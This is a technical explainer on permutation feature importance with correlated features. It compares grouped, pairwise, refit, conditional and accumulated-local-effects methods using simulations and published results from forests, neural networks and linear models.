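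Clustering requires only one retraining, but it has drawbacks. The new scores describe a different model, so they can't be used to explain the original forest. The analyst chooses the cut by eye, and the cut at 1 is coarse. Two single features can never be more than 1 apart, so this cut merges any two that would otherwise be left on their own, however unrelated they are. Pairwise correlations also miss some redundancy. For example, a total is fully redundant when its ten parts are also in the table, even if its correlation with each part is modest. The distance also ignores the sign of a correlation, so the two features with a correlation of −0.9 would probably land in one cluster, and discarding either would cut the explained variance from 80% to 4%. Comparing accuracy before and after discarding features, as the example does, guards against this mistake.

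Deleting features by their original scores would be worse. The documentation of ELI5, a Python library for inspecting models, warns that a cut-off on importance can remove every feature in a correlated group. In the cancer forest, a cut-off of 0.02 would remove all thirty features.

ELI5's documentation suggests a partial remedy called recursive elimination, which means deleting the lowest-scoring feature, retraining the model, recomputing the importances and repeating. Once most of a group of redundant features has been deleted, the scores of the remaining ones rise. Gregorutti and colleagues compared this with deleting features in the order of a single initial ranking. They used satellite data with 36 features (the brightness of nine neighbouring pixels in four spectral bands) to classify the ground at the central pixel. With five features left, the error was 13% with recomputed scores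 and 48% with the fixed ranking. In 100 runs, the fixed ranking never put any of the nine features from one band in its top ten.

In five simulated problems, however, the two procedures had similar errors when each could keep as many features as it needed. Recomputing helped mainly when the final model had to be small, and it requires retraining the model for every deletion.

### Shuffling a group together

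Grouped permutation, which gives a single score to several columns shuffled together, keeps the original model and all its features. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features* (2025) illustrates the advantage in models that add up a separate curve for each feature. In one simulation the target depends on a single feature, and a second feature is a noisy copy of it. As the noise shrinks, the importance of the pair stays constant, while the individual importances shift until each feature has half. (Permutation importance under squared loss would give each only a quarter of the group's score, because it squares the weights.)

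A large astronomical data set shows the same effect with real measurements. Sadeghi and Karami (2026), in *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification*, trained models to sort 3.65 million light sources into galaxies, quasars and stars. Three of the twelve features in one model contained the same information: a source's apparent radius, the logarithm of that radius and, in effect, its inverse. They measured performance by macro-F₁, the average across classes of a score that is high only if the model finds most members of a class and rarely puts other sources in it. Shuffling the three features separately lowered macro-F₁ by 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005. Shuffling them together lowered it by 0.0021, three times the sum of the separate drops.

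Choosing the groups is difficult because thirty features can form more than a billion of them, so an analyst has to rely on correlations or knowledge of the subject. Sadeghi and Karami grouped their features by physical meaning and gave surface brightness its own group, although they calculate it partly from the same radius. Surface brightness stayed intact while they shuffled the size features, so the forest may still have had some information about size, and 0.0021 may understate the importance of size.

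At Pinterest, Arun and colleagues picked 189 feature groups because none seemed to matter when shuffled alone. They shuffled these groups together, adding one group at a time. Of the 176 additions that changed the result, 68 made the predictions worse. Their system can test another set on three million rows in 41 seconds, while retraining the model without a candidate set typically takes days. They point out that grouping does not produce conditional importance or prevent unrealistic combinations of inputs.

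### Pairs and single features

Pairwise permutation is meant to avoid the need to choose groups of features by testing every pair. Maasland, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Models via Pairwise permutations algorithm*, shuffle two features in the training data, retrain the model and record how much its test loss rises. They do the same for each feature by itself. A feature's final score is a weighted average of its own result and the results of all the pairs that include it, where each pair is weighted by the absolute correlation between its two features. If a feature is uncorrelated with the others, its score is just its own result.

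They tested this on 1,000 simulated examples with ten features of known strength and one column of noise. Two equally strong features had a correlation of 0.9. The ordinary score ranked both too low, with or without retraining, while the pairwise score recovered the correct order. But when they correlated a strong feature with one that had no effect, the strong feature moved down in the pairwise ranking and the useless one moved up. This follows from the definition, which gives the useless feature 0.9/1.9, or 47%, of the pair's joint importance when the correlation is 0.9.

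Maasland and colleagues describe the method as not yet optimal for more than two correlated features. It fails with three identical copies of a feature, because the retrained model can always learn from an unshuffled copy, so each copy and each pair of copies scores zero. The number of retrainings also grows with the square of the number of features. Their second data set, on gut bacteria in people with and without type 2 diabetes, had 377 features, which would have required 71,253 retrainings for one split of the data. They reduced the number by skipping pairs with a correlation below 0.3.

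Single-feature refits take less computation, and a feature's duplicates can't lower its score because the model doesn't include them. However, every copy gets full credit, so ten high scores may reflect ten separate signals or one signal repeated ten times. Features that help only in combination, as with exclusive-or, are also missed.

The next table shows the result of each method on ten identical copies of a signal with variance σ², assuming a model that learns perfectly. The last column gives the number of additional models to train for a dataset with 30 features.

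| Method | Result for the ten copies | Models to train |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one copy, model averages all ten | 0.02σ² each | 0 |
| Shuffle all ten together | 2σ² for the group | 0 |
| Pairwise permutation | 0 each | up to 465 |
| Leave-one-out refit | 0 each | 30 |
| Single-feature refit | σ² each | 30 |
| Keep one per cluster, retrain, shuffle it | 2σ² for the kept copy | 1 |

### When a whole group scores zero

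If a group of features scores zero, redundancy among them was probably not hiding their importance in that model. An exception is a model that uses the difference between two identical features, which is always zero. Shuffling both together keeps the difference at zero, but shuffling only one changes it and can greatly change the predictions. The individual scores would reveal this, so it is worth computing them as well as the group score.

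Even when a whole group of features scores zero, a feature outside the group may supply the same information. The forest in which the three size features jointly scored 0.0021 also had each source's redshift, a measure of how far its light has shifted towards longer wavelengths. Stars in our own galaxy have a redshift close to zero, so the forest could tell them from galaxies with little use of apparent size. When Sadeghi and Karami trained a forest without redshift, shuffling the same three features together lowered the score by 0.1422, about 68 times as much. The size features therefore carry information about the classes, but the first forest barely relied on them because redshift was more useful.

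A high permutation importance does not prove that a feature is indispensable either. Shuffling redshift lowered the first forest's macro-F₁ by 0.5312, but the forest trained without it scored 0.9542, only 0.029 below the original 0.9830. The retrained forest could use other features to replace most of what redshift contributed. An analyst therefore has to retrain without a group of features to learn whether it is dispensable, and train a model on that group alone to learn whether it carries any information.

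Even retraining without a feature shows only whether it matters for the outcomes that somebody measures. For a Pinterest model that rates how relevant a result is to a search, Arun and colleagues selected three nested sets of 32, 48 and 59 features out of 111. Accuracy barely changed when they disabled each set in the existing model or when they retrained the model without it. They then tested all three retrained models on live traffic. Search quality held steady in every case, but removing 59 features worsened a secondary measure that the company monitors, so Pinterest removed 48.

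## A ten-feature simulation: scores inflated by impossible combinations of inputs

Correlation lowered the scores in the cancer data because the features could substitute for one another. It can also raise scores, because shuffling one of two correlated features creates rows that could never occur, and the score then depends on what the model predicts for them. Predicting for combinations of inputs unlike any in the training data is called *extrapolation*.

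Ewald and colleagues give a small example. Y and X₁ are independent standard normal variables, X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, and the model predicts X₁ − X₂. On unshuffled data the prediction is always 0, the best possible prediction, and the squared loss is 1, the variance of Y. Shuffling replaces X₁ with an unrelated draw X₁′, so the error becomes Y − X₁′ + X₂. This combines three independent standard normal variables, so the loss rises to 3. X₁ therefore scores 2, although it is independent of Y.

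As with the ten identical copies earlier, testing on held-out data can't detect the problem. A model that predicts 10·(X₁ − X₂) is just as accurate on real rows, but X₁ scores 200.

Real tables contain milder versions of this. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, note that if a table records both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In data from gamma-ray telescopes, one feature can be calculated exactly from others. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives the example of an image's density, which is the logarithm of its size divided by the product of its width and length. If only the width is shuffled, the density no longer matches the size, width and length.

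Shuffling can create unlikely combinations of inputs even when the features aren't exactly related. Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9. After one is shuffled, about 54% of the rows have a larger gap between the two values than 95% of the real rows do.

### Ten features with known coefficients

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, whose final version appeared in 2021, measured the effect on data where they knew the right answer. They generated the target from ten features:

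y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and every feature is uniform between 0 and 1. In one version of the simulation, all ten features are independent. In the other, x₁ and x₂ come from two normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, each converted to its percentile to make it uniform.

For the true equation, each feature's importance is again twice the variance of its term, whether or not the features are correlated. Hooker and colleagues compared the features' ranks, from 1 (least important) to 10 (most important).

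| Feature | Coefficient | Importance in the true equation | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₆ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₇ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 2 |
| x₈ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 3 |
| x₁ to x₅ | 1 | 0.167 each | 6 on average |
| x₉ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 9 |
| x₁₀ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 10 |

The simulation used a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units, each trained on 2,000 rows. It ranked the features by shuffling each one, and averaged the ranks over 50 simulated data sets. When the features were independent, all three kinds of model reproduced the true order. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, only the linear model did. The forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one.

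More data helped only partly. In a second experiment, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and varied the sample from 100 to 5,000 rows. With weak correlation, the inflation disappeared in the larger samples. With strong correlation, the average rank of x₁ and x₂ fell as the sample grew but never went below 5. Their correct rank is 4, because they share places 3 to 5 with x₈. (The paper gives the correct value as 4 in one place and 5 in another.)

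Such errors matter when people use the scores to discard features. An analyst who repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring feature could keep both x₁ and x₂ and lose features that contribute more.

The result for neural networks is less certain than the one for forests. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test with different software. Their forests again gave x₁ and x₂ inflated scores, but their networks' scores stayed close to those for independent features. These networks had an average squared error of about 0.01 on new data, which is the variance of the noise, so they had learned the equation almost perfectly where there was data. They evidently also followed it closely where there was no data, although they could have fitted the training data without doing so.

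### Why the linear model kept the right order

The linear model has one coefficient per feature and uses it for every row. Since the true equation is also linear, a linear model that fits the real rows well is about right on the impossible ones too. A forest or a network can learn many different functions that give the same predictions on the real rows but different predictions elsewhere.

Hooker and colleagues show the effect in forests with a simpler target, y = x₁ plus a little noise. A second feature, x₂, has a correlation of about 0.9 with x₁ but no effect on y. Suppose both features are 0.9 in some row, and shuffling changes x₂ to 0.1. The right prediction is still 0.9, but the training data has no rows with a high x₁ and a low x₂. Each tree puts the altered row in one of its final branches and predicts the average outcome of the training rows there. In some trees both features are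 high in those rows, and in others both are low. The forest averages the trees, so its prediction drops well below 0.9, and x₂ receives importance even though it isn't in the true equation.

This explains only why an irrelevant feature gains importance. To explain why x₁ and x₂ both gained in the ten-feature test, Hooker and colleagues add that correlated features have a stronger joint signal. The variance of x₁ + x₂ is 0.167 when they are independent and about 0.315 when they are correlated as in the simulation. A split on either feature captures much of that variance, so the trees split on these two features more often.

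Neural networks have a different problem. Their predictions away from the data vary from one training run to the next. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) trained 100 networks, each on a new sample of 200 rows. The target was x₁ + x₂² plus noise, and the two features were almost equal in every row. Under the true function, their importances are nearly the same, at 0.41 and 0.43, measured as the square root of the rise in squared loss. The networks' average scores were close to these values, at 0.47 and 0.51, but the most extreme network's scores were 0.20 for x₁ and 0.93 for x₂. In cross-validation, all the networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, so an accuracy check would not have singled that one out.

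Linear regression can also give inflated scores when its formula is wrong or includes products of features. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted one with all pairwise products to the Boston housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 features. It had the best test R² of their three models, 0.92, against 0.85 for a neural network and 0.80 for a random forest. But shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised its squared loss by about 220. The variance of house values is 84, so the model's predictions after shuffling were far worse than predicting the average house value every time. The increase in loss was 0.72 with conditional permutation, which keeps the replacement values plausible.

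The forest's scores changed much less. A forest's prediction is an average of outcomes in its training data, so it stays within their range for any input, whereas products of features have no such limit.

### Extrapolation can also lower a score

The flat predictions that limit a forest's errors can also make a feature look less important than it is. Zhu and Apley simulated 10,000 rows with four features. The target depends on the first three and on an interaction between x₁ and x₂. The correlation between x₂ and x₃ is 0.9. A neural network, boosted trees (trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones) and a random forest all had a cross-validated R² of about 0.97, close to the maximum possible. The table shows the three models' importance scores, converted to squared loss, and the values for the true function.

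| Feature | True function | Neural network | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5.33 | 5.32 | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| x₂ | 5.33 | 5.39 | 4.17 | 3.48 |
| x₃ | 2.67 | 2.49 | 3.12 | 4.03 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The forest understates the importance of x₂ by about a third and overstates that of x₃ by about half, which reverses their order. A likely reason is that when x₂ changes and x₃ stays the same, many trees still assign the row according to x₃, so the prediction changes too little. When Zhu and Apley tested the three models on new rows with independent features, the boosted trees and especially the forest were much less accurate than the network.

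For the best possible model, a feature's score is never smaller than the feature's conditional information, however the model extrapolates. A worse model's score can fall below that limit, but only by as much as the model falls short of the best possible one.

### At least one more model

Hooker and colleagues conclude that analysts should not use permutation importance on the original model when features depend on one another. They argue that a trustworthy score requires fitting at least one more model. One option is to model the feature given the other features, which supplies realistic replacement values. Another is to train a new model of the target without the feature or with a shuffled version of it. In their simulation, these alternatives all ranked the ten features in the same order.

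Some of the difference between the ordinary and alternative scores also arises because they measure different things. The alternatives ranked x₁ and x₂ lower when the two were correlated, because each could partly replace the other. These lower rankings correctly reflect the information each feature adds when the others are known, but they do not estimate the coefficients in the equation.

The same caution applies to their example with real data, a forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high in ordinary permutation importance but low when they shuffled it and trained a new forest. Extrapolation may have inflated the first score, but the data also include a "feels-like" temperature, which a new forest can use instead.

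Retraining on shuffled data can also make irrelevant features appear useful. Hooker and colleagues added irrelevant features to the ten-feature equation, each correlated at 0.7 with one of the original features, and tested whether the added group improved predictions. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm about 5% of the time. When the comparison model was trained on shuffled versions of the added features, false alarms were far more common in many settings, especially with many added features. With realistic replacements, the rate was close to 5%. They therefore regard combining realistic replacement with retraining as essentially the gold standard.

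### Explaining the model or explaining the world

The case against permutation importance assumes that the analyst wants to learn about the world. Hooker and colleagues distinguish this aim from a "model audit", in which the analyst takes the fitted model as given and summarises its behaviour. In an audit, the score of 2 in the X₁ − X₂ example is correct. If X₁ and X₂ were two sensors that normally agree, the score would be a useful warning that the predictions go wrong when one of them fails.

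Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend a similar position for Shapley values, which have one version that breaks the dependence between features, as shuffling does, and another that preserves it. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults and used each version to rank the features for every applicant. They then set the top-ranked features to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they followed the ranking that ignored dependence, so that ranking would have been more useful to an applicant who wanted to change the model's decision.

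The version that preserved dependence between features did better when the aim was to discover which features affect the outcome. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso. This version recovered more of the 40 because it also assigned importance to correlated genes that the lasso had left out.

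The loan example supports the audit view, but it is an easy case because a logistic regression applies the same formula to every input and so doesn't behave erratically away from the data. For a forest or a network, an audit should include impossible inputs only if the model might receive them. A faulty sensor can produce a strange combination of readings, but shuffling a column can create records that no hospital will send to a model, such as that of a pregnant man.

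Zhu and Apley also want to explain the fitted model, but without extrapolation. They object to scores based on realistic replacements because these shrink towards zero as two features become more correlated, even if the model gives both large coefficients. Their method moves a feature in small steps from values in the data, records how the prediction changes at each step and adds up the changes. In the four-feature simulation, one version came within about 7% of the true values for x₁, x₂ and x₃ in all three models. The method requires no additional model of the target or the features, which partly answers the claim that one is always necessary. However, it measures changes in predictions, not in loss, so it can't show whether a feature makes the predictions more accurate.

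### TRIP: testing whether shuffling forces a forest to extrapolate

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test that warns analysts when extrapolation may have distorted a permutation score. (The name stands for Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation.) It is designed for random forests and works as follows:

1. Add a column of uniform random numbers to the data as a baseline, and train the forest.
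2. Shuffle a feature. For each altered row, find the training rows in the same final branch of each tree, since these determine the prediction.
3. Measure the average distance from the altered row to those training rows. A large distance means that the forest is predicting from examples unlike the row.
4. Do the same with the baseline column shuffled instead, and average the difference between the two distances over all rows.
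5. Randomly swap the two distances within each row many times. The p-value is the share of these random versions with a more extreme average difference than the real one.

The baseline is needed because even an ordinary row lies some distance from the training rows in its branch. Shuffling a column that is independent of everything else produces rows that could have come from the original data, so their distances show what to expect without extrapolation.

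The test assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that if shuffling the feature causes no extra extrapolation, swapping the two distances within a row should make no statistical difference. This is a stronger assumption than an average difference of zero, because two distances can have the same average and still differ in other ways. Foote and Krizanc, however, say that exchangeability clearly holds when the average difference is zero.

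They tried the test on simulated data sets of 500 rows with eight features. When two features had a correlation of 0.75 and the rest were independent, the p-values for the correlated pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median for each independent feature was well above 0.5. The results were similar when the two dependent features were the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are uncorrelated but closely related. With a correlation of only 0.25 among three features, the middle half of the p-values ran from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and the importance scores were only slightly inflated.

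An exactly calibrated test would give a median p-value of 0.5 when there is nothing to find. The higher medians suggest that TRIP is a conservative test. Foote and Krizanc advise against relying on the usual threshold of 0.05.

They judged TRIP by whether low p-values coincided with a large gap between ordinary and conditional permutation importance, which they treated as the truth. This standard is questionable because the two scores can differ even when the model makes no error on the shuffled rows. For example, for a correct linear model with a coefficient of 1 and two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.75, the ordinary score is 2 and the conditional score is 0.875. TRIP detects that shuffled rows are far from the training data, but it doesn't check whether the forest's predictions for them are wrong.

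A high p-value can also mislead when there are many features, because all rows end up about equally far apart and distances become less informative. In simulations with 10 to 250 features and 50 to 150 rows, the p-values for dependent features rose as features were added, whichever distance measure Foote and Krizanc used. They suggest first combining the features into a few components, each a weighted sum of some of the originals. They reduced 630 genes from a prostate cancer study to seven components. The three components with the lowest p-values also had the largest gaps between ordinary and conditional importance, but the test set had only 34 patients, so the evidence was weak. The scores also apply to combinations of genes, so they can't show which individual gene the forest relies on.

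## Twelve simulated predictors: conditional permutation changes what a zero means

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) introduced conditional permutation importance for forests. The method reduces extrapolation by using realistic replacement values. It also changes what a zero means, because a feature that predicts the target well scores zero if the other features already carry its information.

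They tested the method on data simulated from a linear equation with twelve features, or predictors:

y = 5x₁ + 5x₂ + 2x₃ + 0·x₄ − 5x₅ − 5x₆ − 2x₇ + 0·x₈ + … + 0·x₁₂ + noise

Every feature is normally distributed with variance 1. Features x₁ to x₄ have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, and the other eight are independent. Features x₅ to x₈ have the same coefficients as x₁ to x₄ except for the sign, so each correlated feature has an uncorrelated counterpart with an equally large effect.

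### Why x₄ scored high

With plain shuffling, the forests' importance scores were too high for all four correlated features. x₄ scored clearly higher than x₈, although neither has any effect in the equation.

The gap depended on how many randomly picked features the trees could choose from at each split. Strobl and colleagues tried 1, 3 and 8, and the overstatement was greatest with 1. When x₄ is the only candidate, the tree has to use it as a substitute for x₁ or x₂. When x₄ is one of three candidates, at least one of x₁ and x₂ is also available 35% of the time, and with eight candidates, 89% of the time.

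Trees can also split on x₄ before features that do affect the target, because the algorithm chooses the first split by evaluating each feature by itself. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, repeated the simulation and calculated that x₄ has a correlation of 0.78 with the target, because it rises and falls with x₁, x₂ and x₃. The correlation for x₅ is only −0.36, despite its coefficient of −5. With more than one candidate feature per split, the trees of Strobl and colleagues used x₄ for the first split more often than x₅.

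### Two kinds of dependence

Strobl and colleagues also identified a problem with the shuffling itself. Shuffling a column leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged only if that column is independent of all the others, including the target. Plain shuffling therefore tests whether a feature is independent of both the target and the other features. Dependence on either can raise the score, although analysts usually care only about dependence on the target.

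Conditional permutation is meant to test whether a feature is related to the target among examples with similar values of the other features. In the paper's example, hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher death rates, but this correlation disappears among hospitals whose patients were equally ill.

But dependence on other features can't raise the score of a feature that the model ignores. If the true equation is used as the model, x₄ has a plain score of 0 however strongly it correlates with x₁. The forests gave x₄ a positive score because they had split on it, and shuffling it then made them extrapolate.

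To test what happens when no feature affects the target, Nicodemus and colleagues kept the correlations, set every coefficient to zero and simulated 500 data sets of 2,000 rows. The plain scores of the correlated features were only about 0.014 higher than those of the others, a difference the researchers consider negligible. Correlation among the features therefore barely raises their scores when none of them affects the target, but it inflates a feature's score when that feature correlates with one that does.

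Scores scaled by their standard error did worse. Only they were substantially biased when no feature had an effect, and they also grew with the number of trees.

Nicodemus and colleagues doubt that the higher plain scores should always count as a bias. A linear regression on x₄ alone gives it a coefficient of 10.8, while a regression on all twelve features gives it approximately 0. The forests' plain scores fell between these two views of x₄. High scores for correlated features can be useful in genetics. Neighbouring markers on a chromosome tend to correlate, so high scores for several neighbours can point to the region that contains the causal variant. Some of the researchers behind the conditional method later agreed in a letter, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, that high scores for features like x₄ are "not outright wrong".

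### Shuffling within cells

The remedy of Strobl and colleagues uses the splits that the forest has already learned:

1. Measure one tree's accuracy on its out-of-bag examples.
2. Choose which other features to hold roughly constant. In the simulation, these were the features that had a correlation of at least 0.2 with the one being scored.
3. Collect every value at which the tree splits those features, and extend each cut across the whole data space. The cuts divide the space into a grid of cells.
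4. Shuffle the scored feature only among out-of-bag examples in the same cell, and measure the accuracy again.
5. Subtract, and average the differences over all trees.

Suppose a tree splits x₁ at 0 and x₂ at −1 and 1, giving a grid of six cells. An example with high x₁ and x₂ can receive a new x₄ only from another such example, so the new value is usually high too.

With conditional permutation, x₁ and x₂ scored almost the same as x₅ and x₆. The scores of x₃ and x₄ fell but stayed somewhat above those of x₇ and x₈. Strobl and colleagues suggest that this gap remains because the trees choose the uncorrelated features less often and lower in the tree. The width of the cells probably matters too, since x₁ and x₄ still vary together within a cell. Zhu and Apley point out that conditioning on many features requires cells wide enough to contain enough examples to shuffle, so the model may still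 have to extrapolate.

Cells that are too small cause the opposite problem. If each contains only one example, shuffling changes nothing and every feature scores zero. Debeer and Strobl (2020) warn in *Conditional permutation importance revisited* that very fine grids can make all the scores meaningless this way, although they found only limited evidence of it in their simulations.

They also found faults in how the original software chose which features to hold constant. It included any feature whose association with the feature being scored had a p-value below 0.8, a cut-off that admits about 80% of unrelated features. For two continuous features, its test detected only linear relationships, so it missed a perfect U-shaped one. Their new version chooses the features separately for each tree, uses a test that also detects non-linear relationships, and lowers the cut-off to 0.05. They recommend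 computing the scores with several cut-offs, including one so strict that it gives the plain score, because a change in the ranking can be more informative than any single result.

On real data, the change can be modest. Strobl and colleagues used 104 chemical properties to predict whether each of 310 amino-acid sequences would bind to a target molecule. When the properties were ranked by conditional importance, polarity at the third position rose from 11th place to 7th, overtaking two properties that correlated with influential ones.

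### What a conditional zero leaves open

The next table shows what a model that had learned the twelve-feature equation perfectly would score under squared loss. As before, "alone" means a refit on that feature only, and "without" means a refit on all the other features. The target's variance is about 189. Once the other features are known, each of x₁ to x₄ keeps only 13% of its variance, which shrinks the conditional scores.

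| Features | Coefficient | Alone | Without | Plain permutation | Conditional permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 5 | 128 | 3.3 | 50 | 6.6 |
| x₃ | 2 | 121 | 0.5 | 8 | 1.1 |
| x₄ | 0 | 117 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₅, x₆ | −5 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| x₇ | −2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| x₈ to x₁₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both x₄ and x₈ have a conditional score of zero, but a model trained on x₄ alone would explain 62% of the target's variance, while one trained on x₈ would explain none.

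According to the table, a strictly conditional score would be almost eight times as high for x₅ as for x₁. Strobl and colleagues found nearly equal scores for the two features, so their cells were probably too wide to hold the other features constant. They counted this result in favour of their method because the two features have equally large coefficients. Nicodemus and colleagues grew larger trees, which give finer cells. With three or eight candidates per split, x₅ and x₆ scored higher than x₁ and x₂, although their scores varied a lot between data sets. The definition requires this order, although Nicodemus and colleagues describe it as an inflation of the uncorrelated features.

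The effect is most extreme when two features are perfect copies of a signal. Given one copy, the only plausible value for the other is the one it already has. Conditional permutation therefore changes nothing, and both copies score zero, even if the model uses only one of them.

More generally, suppose a feature adds no information about the target beyond what the other features provide. Replacing its values with draws from its distribution given the other features leaves the joint distribution of the features and target unchanged. Its expected conditional score is therefore zero for any model, however badly the model extrapolates. For example, in the model that predicts X₁ − X₂ from two identical features, X₁ scores zero instead of the misleading 2 that plain shuffling gave it.

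A conditional score of zero doesn't prove that a feature adds nothing beyond the rest, because a feature that the model never learned to use also scores zero. If the model has learned everything the features offer, a zero does mean that the feature adds nothing beyond the rest, but even then it doesn't prove that the feature carries no information.

### Comparison with a leave-one-out refit

In every row of the table, the conditional score is twice the leave-one-out refit score. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that for a perfect model under squared loss, conditional importance is twice the total index even when features depend on one another, which does not hold for plain importance. The total index is also how much the lowest achievable loss rises when the feature is unavailable. According to *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the refit estimates this increase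 correctly in the long run if both the full and the reduced model approach the best possible predictions.

With imperfect models, the two methods can disagree. Suppose that the target equals X₁, which has variance 1, that X₂ is X₁ plus noise with variance 0.01, and that the model uses X₂ as its prediction. The model's loss is 0.01. The plain score of X₂ is 2, because the model depends only on X₂. The conditional score is 0, because a new draw of X₂ given X₁ is just as close to the target. A model refitted without X₂ learns to use X₁ and has no error, so the refit score of X₂ is −0.01.

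*xplainfi* (2026) describes retraining as a problem when there are many features and training takes a lot of computation. Conditional permutation avoids retraining but needs a way to generate plausible values. Both methods can miss the information in a feature when another feature is a copy of it, but both can score the copies as a group instead. For two perfect copies, removing both and retraining raises the loss from 0 to the full variance of the signal.

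The definition of the refit score also varies. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) compares how well the full and reduced models predict the target. In *LUCID* (2026), the score is the difference between the two models' predictions, so it can't be negative or show whether the feature made the predictions better.

### Gaussian transformation with shuffled residuals

Cells work for forests because the trees' cuts define them. For other models, one option is to predict the feature from all the others and shuffle only the prediction errors, or residuals. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that this method assumes the residuals are independent of the other features, as they are when all the features follow a joint normal distribution. With other distributions, shuffling the residuals can still create impossible values. For example, if a feature never exceeds 1, adding a residual of 0.15 to a prediction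 of 0.95 gives 1.1.

Borgonovo and colleagues avoid such values by first converting every feature to a normal scale:

1. Replace each value with the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution. A median becomes 0, and a value at the 90th percentile becomes 1.28.
2. On this scale, fit a flexible regression that predicts the feature from all the others, and calculate the residual for every row.
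3. Shuffle the residuals across rows and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert each result back to the value at the same percentile of the original feature.
5. Run the frozen model on the new table and subtract the baseline loss as usual.

For example, two features might be uniform between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.9 on the normal scale. In a row where x₂ is 0.9, its transformed value is 1.28, so the regression predicts a transformed value of 0.9 × 1.28 = 1.15 for x₁. If the row receives a residual of −0.5, the new transformed value is 0.65, which is at the 74th percentile, so x₁ becomes 0.74. About 95% of the replacements for this row would lie between 0.62 and 0.98. Plain shuffling would be as likely to give x₁ a value near 0.1 as one near 0.74.

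Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the original ones if the transformed features are jointly normal. The method can fail when they aren't. For example, if x₁ is symmetric around zero and x₂ is its square, then x₁ is equally likely to be positive or negative for any value of x₂, so the regression predicts zero in every row. The residuals then equal the transformed values of x₁, and shuffling them is the same as plain shuffling.

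The method was tested on the ten-feature equation from the previous section. When x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, their true conditional importance is 0.033 each, compared with 0.167 when they are independent. The estimates for the linear models and neural networks nearly matched the true values, while those for the forests varied more. The forests' squared error on new data was 0.12, compared with 0.01 for the other two. This was a favourable test because the simulated features have exactly the kind of dependence that the proof assumes.

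Borgonovo and colleagues also combined the normal scale with knockoffs, which are artificial features built to have the same dependence as the real ones. In the linear regression on the Boston housing data, shuffling residuals cut the zoning feature's score from about 220 to 0.72, but knockoffs cut it only to 54. Both schemes have the same guarantee for jointly normal features, so the large gap suggests that the features in these data aren't jointly normal.

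### The objection that conditional scores are too low

In the ten-feature test, the true conditional importance of x₁ is lower than that of x₇, although the coefficient of x₁ is twice as large. Zhu and Apley consider this a fundamental flaw. For a linear model and two standard normal features with correlation ρ, they derive

conditional importance = 2β²(1 − ρ²)

where β is the feature's coefficient. With a coefficient of 1, the score is 2 when the features are independent, 0.38 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99. An independent feature with a coefficient of 0.5 scores 0.5, so it would rank higher than either of the correlated features once their correlation exceeds 0.87.

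They aim to explain the fitted model. If someone later changes x₁ without changing x₂, the model's prediction changes by the full coefficient, however correlated the two features were in the training data. This is a good reason not to use conditional scores to study a model's response, but it doesn't make them wrong as a measure of what the feature adds. Debeer and Strobl see no single correct position between the two views and say the choice depends on the research question.

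Zhu and Apley's alternative uses *accumulated local effects*. It divides the feature's range into intervals with equal numbers of rows. For each row, it runs the model with the feature set to the lower edge of the row's interval and again with it set to the upper edge, and records the difference between the two predictions. The other features keep their values, so the altered rows stay close to real ones. The method then averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right to get a curve of the feature's effect. The variance of this curve over the data is the feature's main-effect importance.

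Averaging hides interactions, so a second score keeps the differences separate. It links one difference from each interval into a path, which gives many curves instead of one, and takes the variance across all of them. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the model predicts x₁ + x₂ + 2(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5). The slope for x₁ is 2x₂, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The average curve has a slope of 1 and a variance of 0.083, while the separate curves have a higher variance of 0.111 because of the interaction.

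The simplest way to form the paths is to link the smallest difference from each interval, then the second smallest, and so on. In forests and boosted trees, whose predictions are jagged, this can make noise look like an interaction. Zhu and Apley therefore also offer a version that links rows with similar values of the other features.

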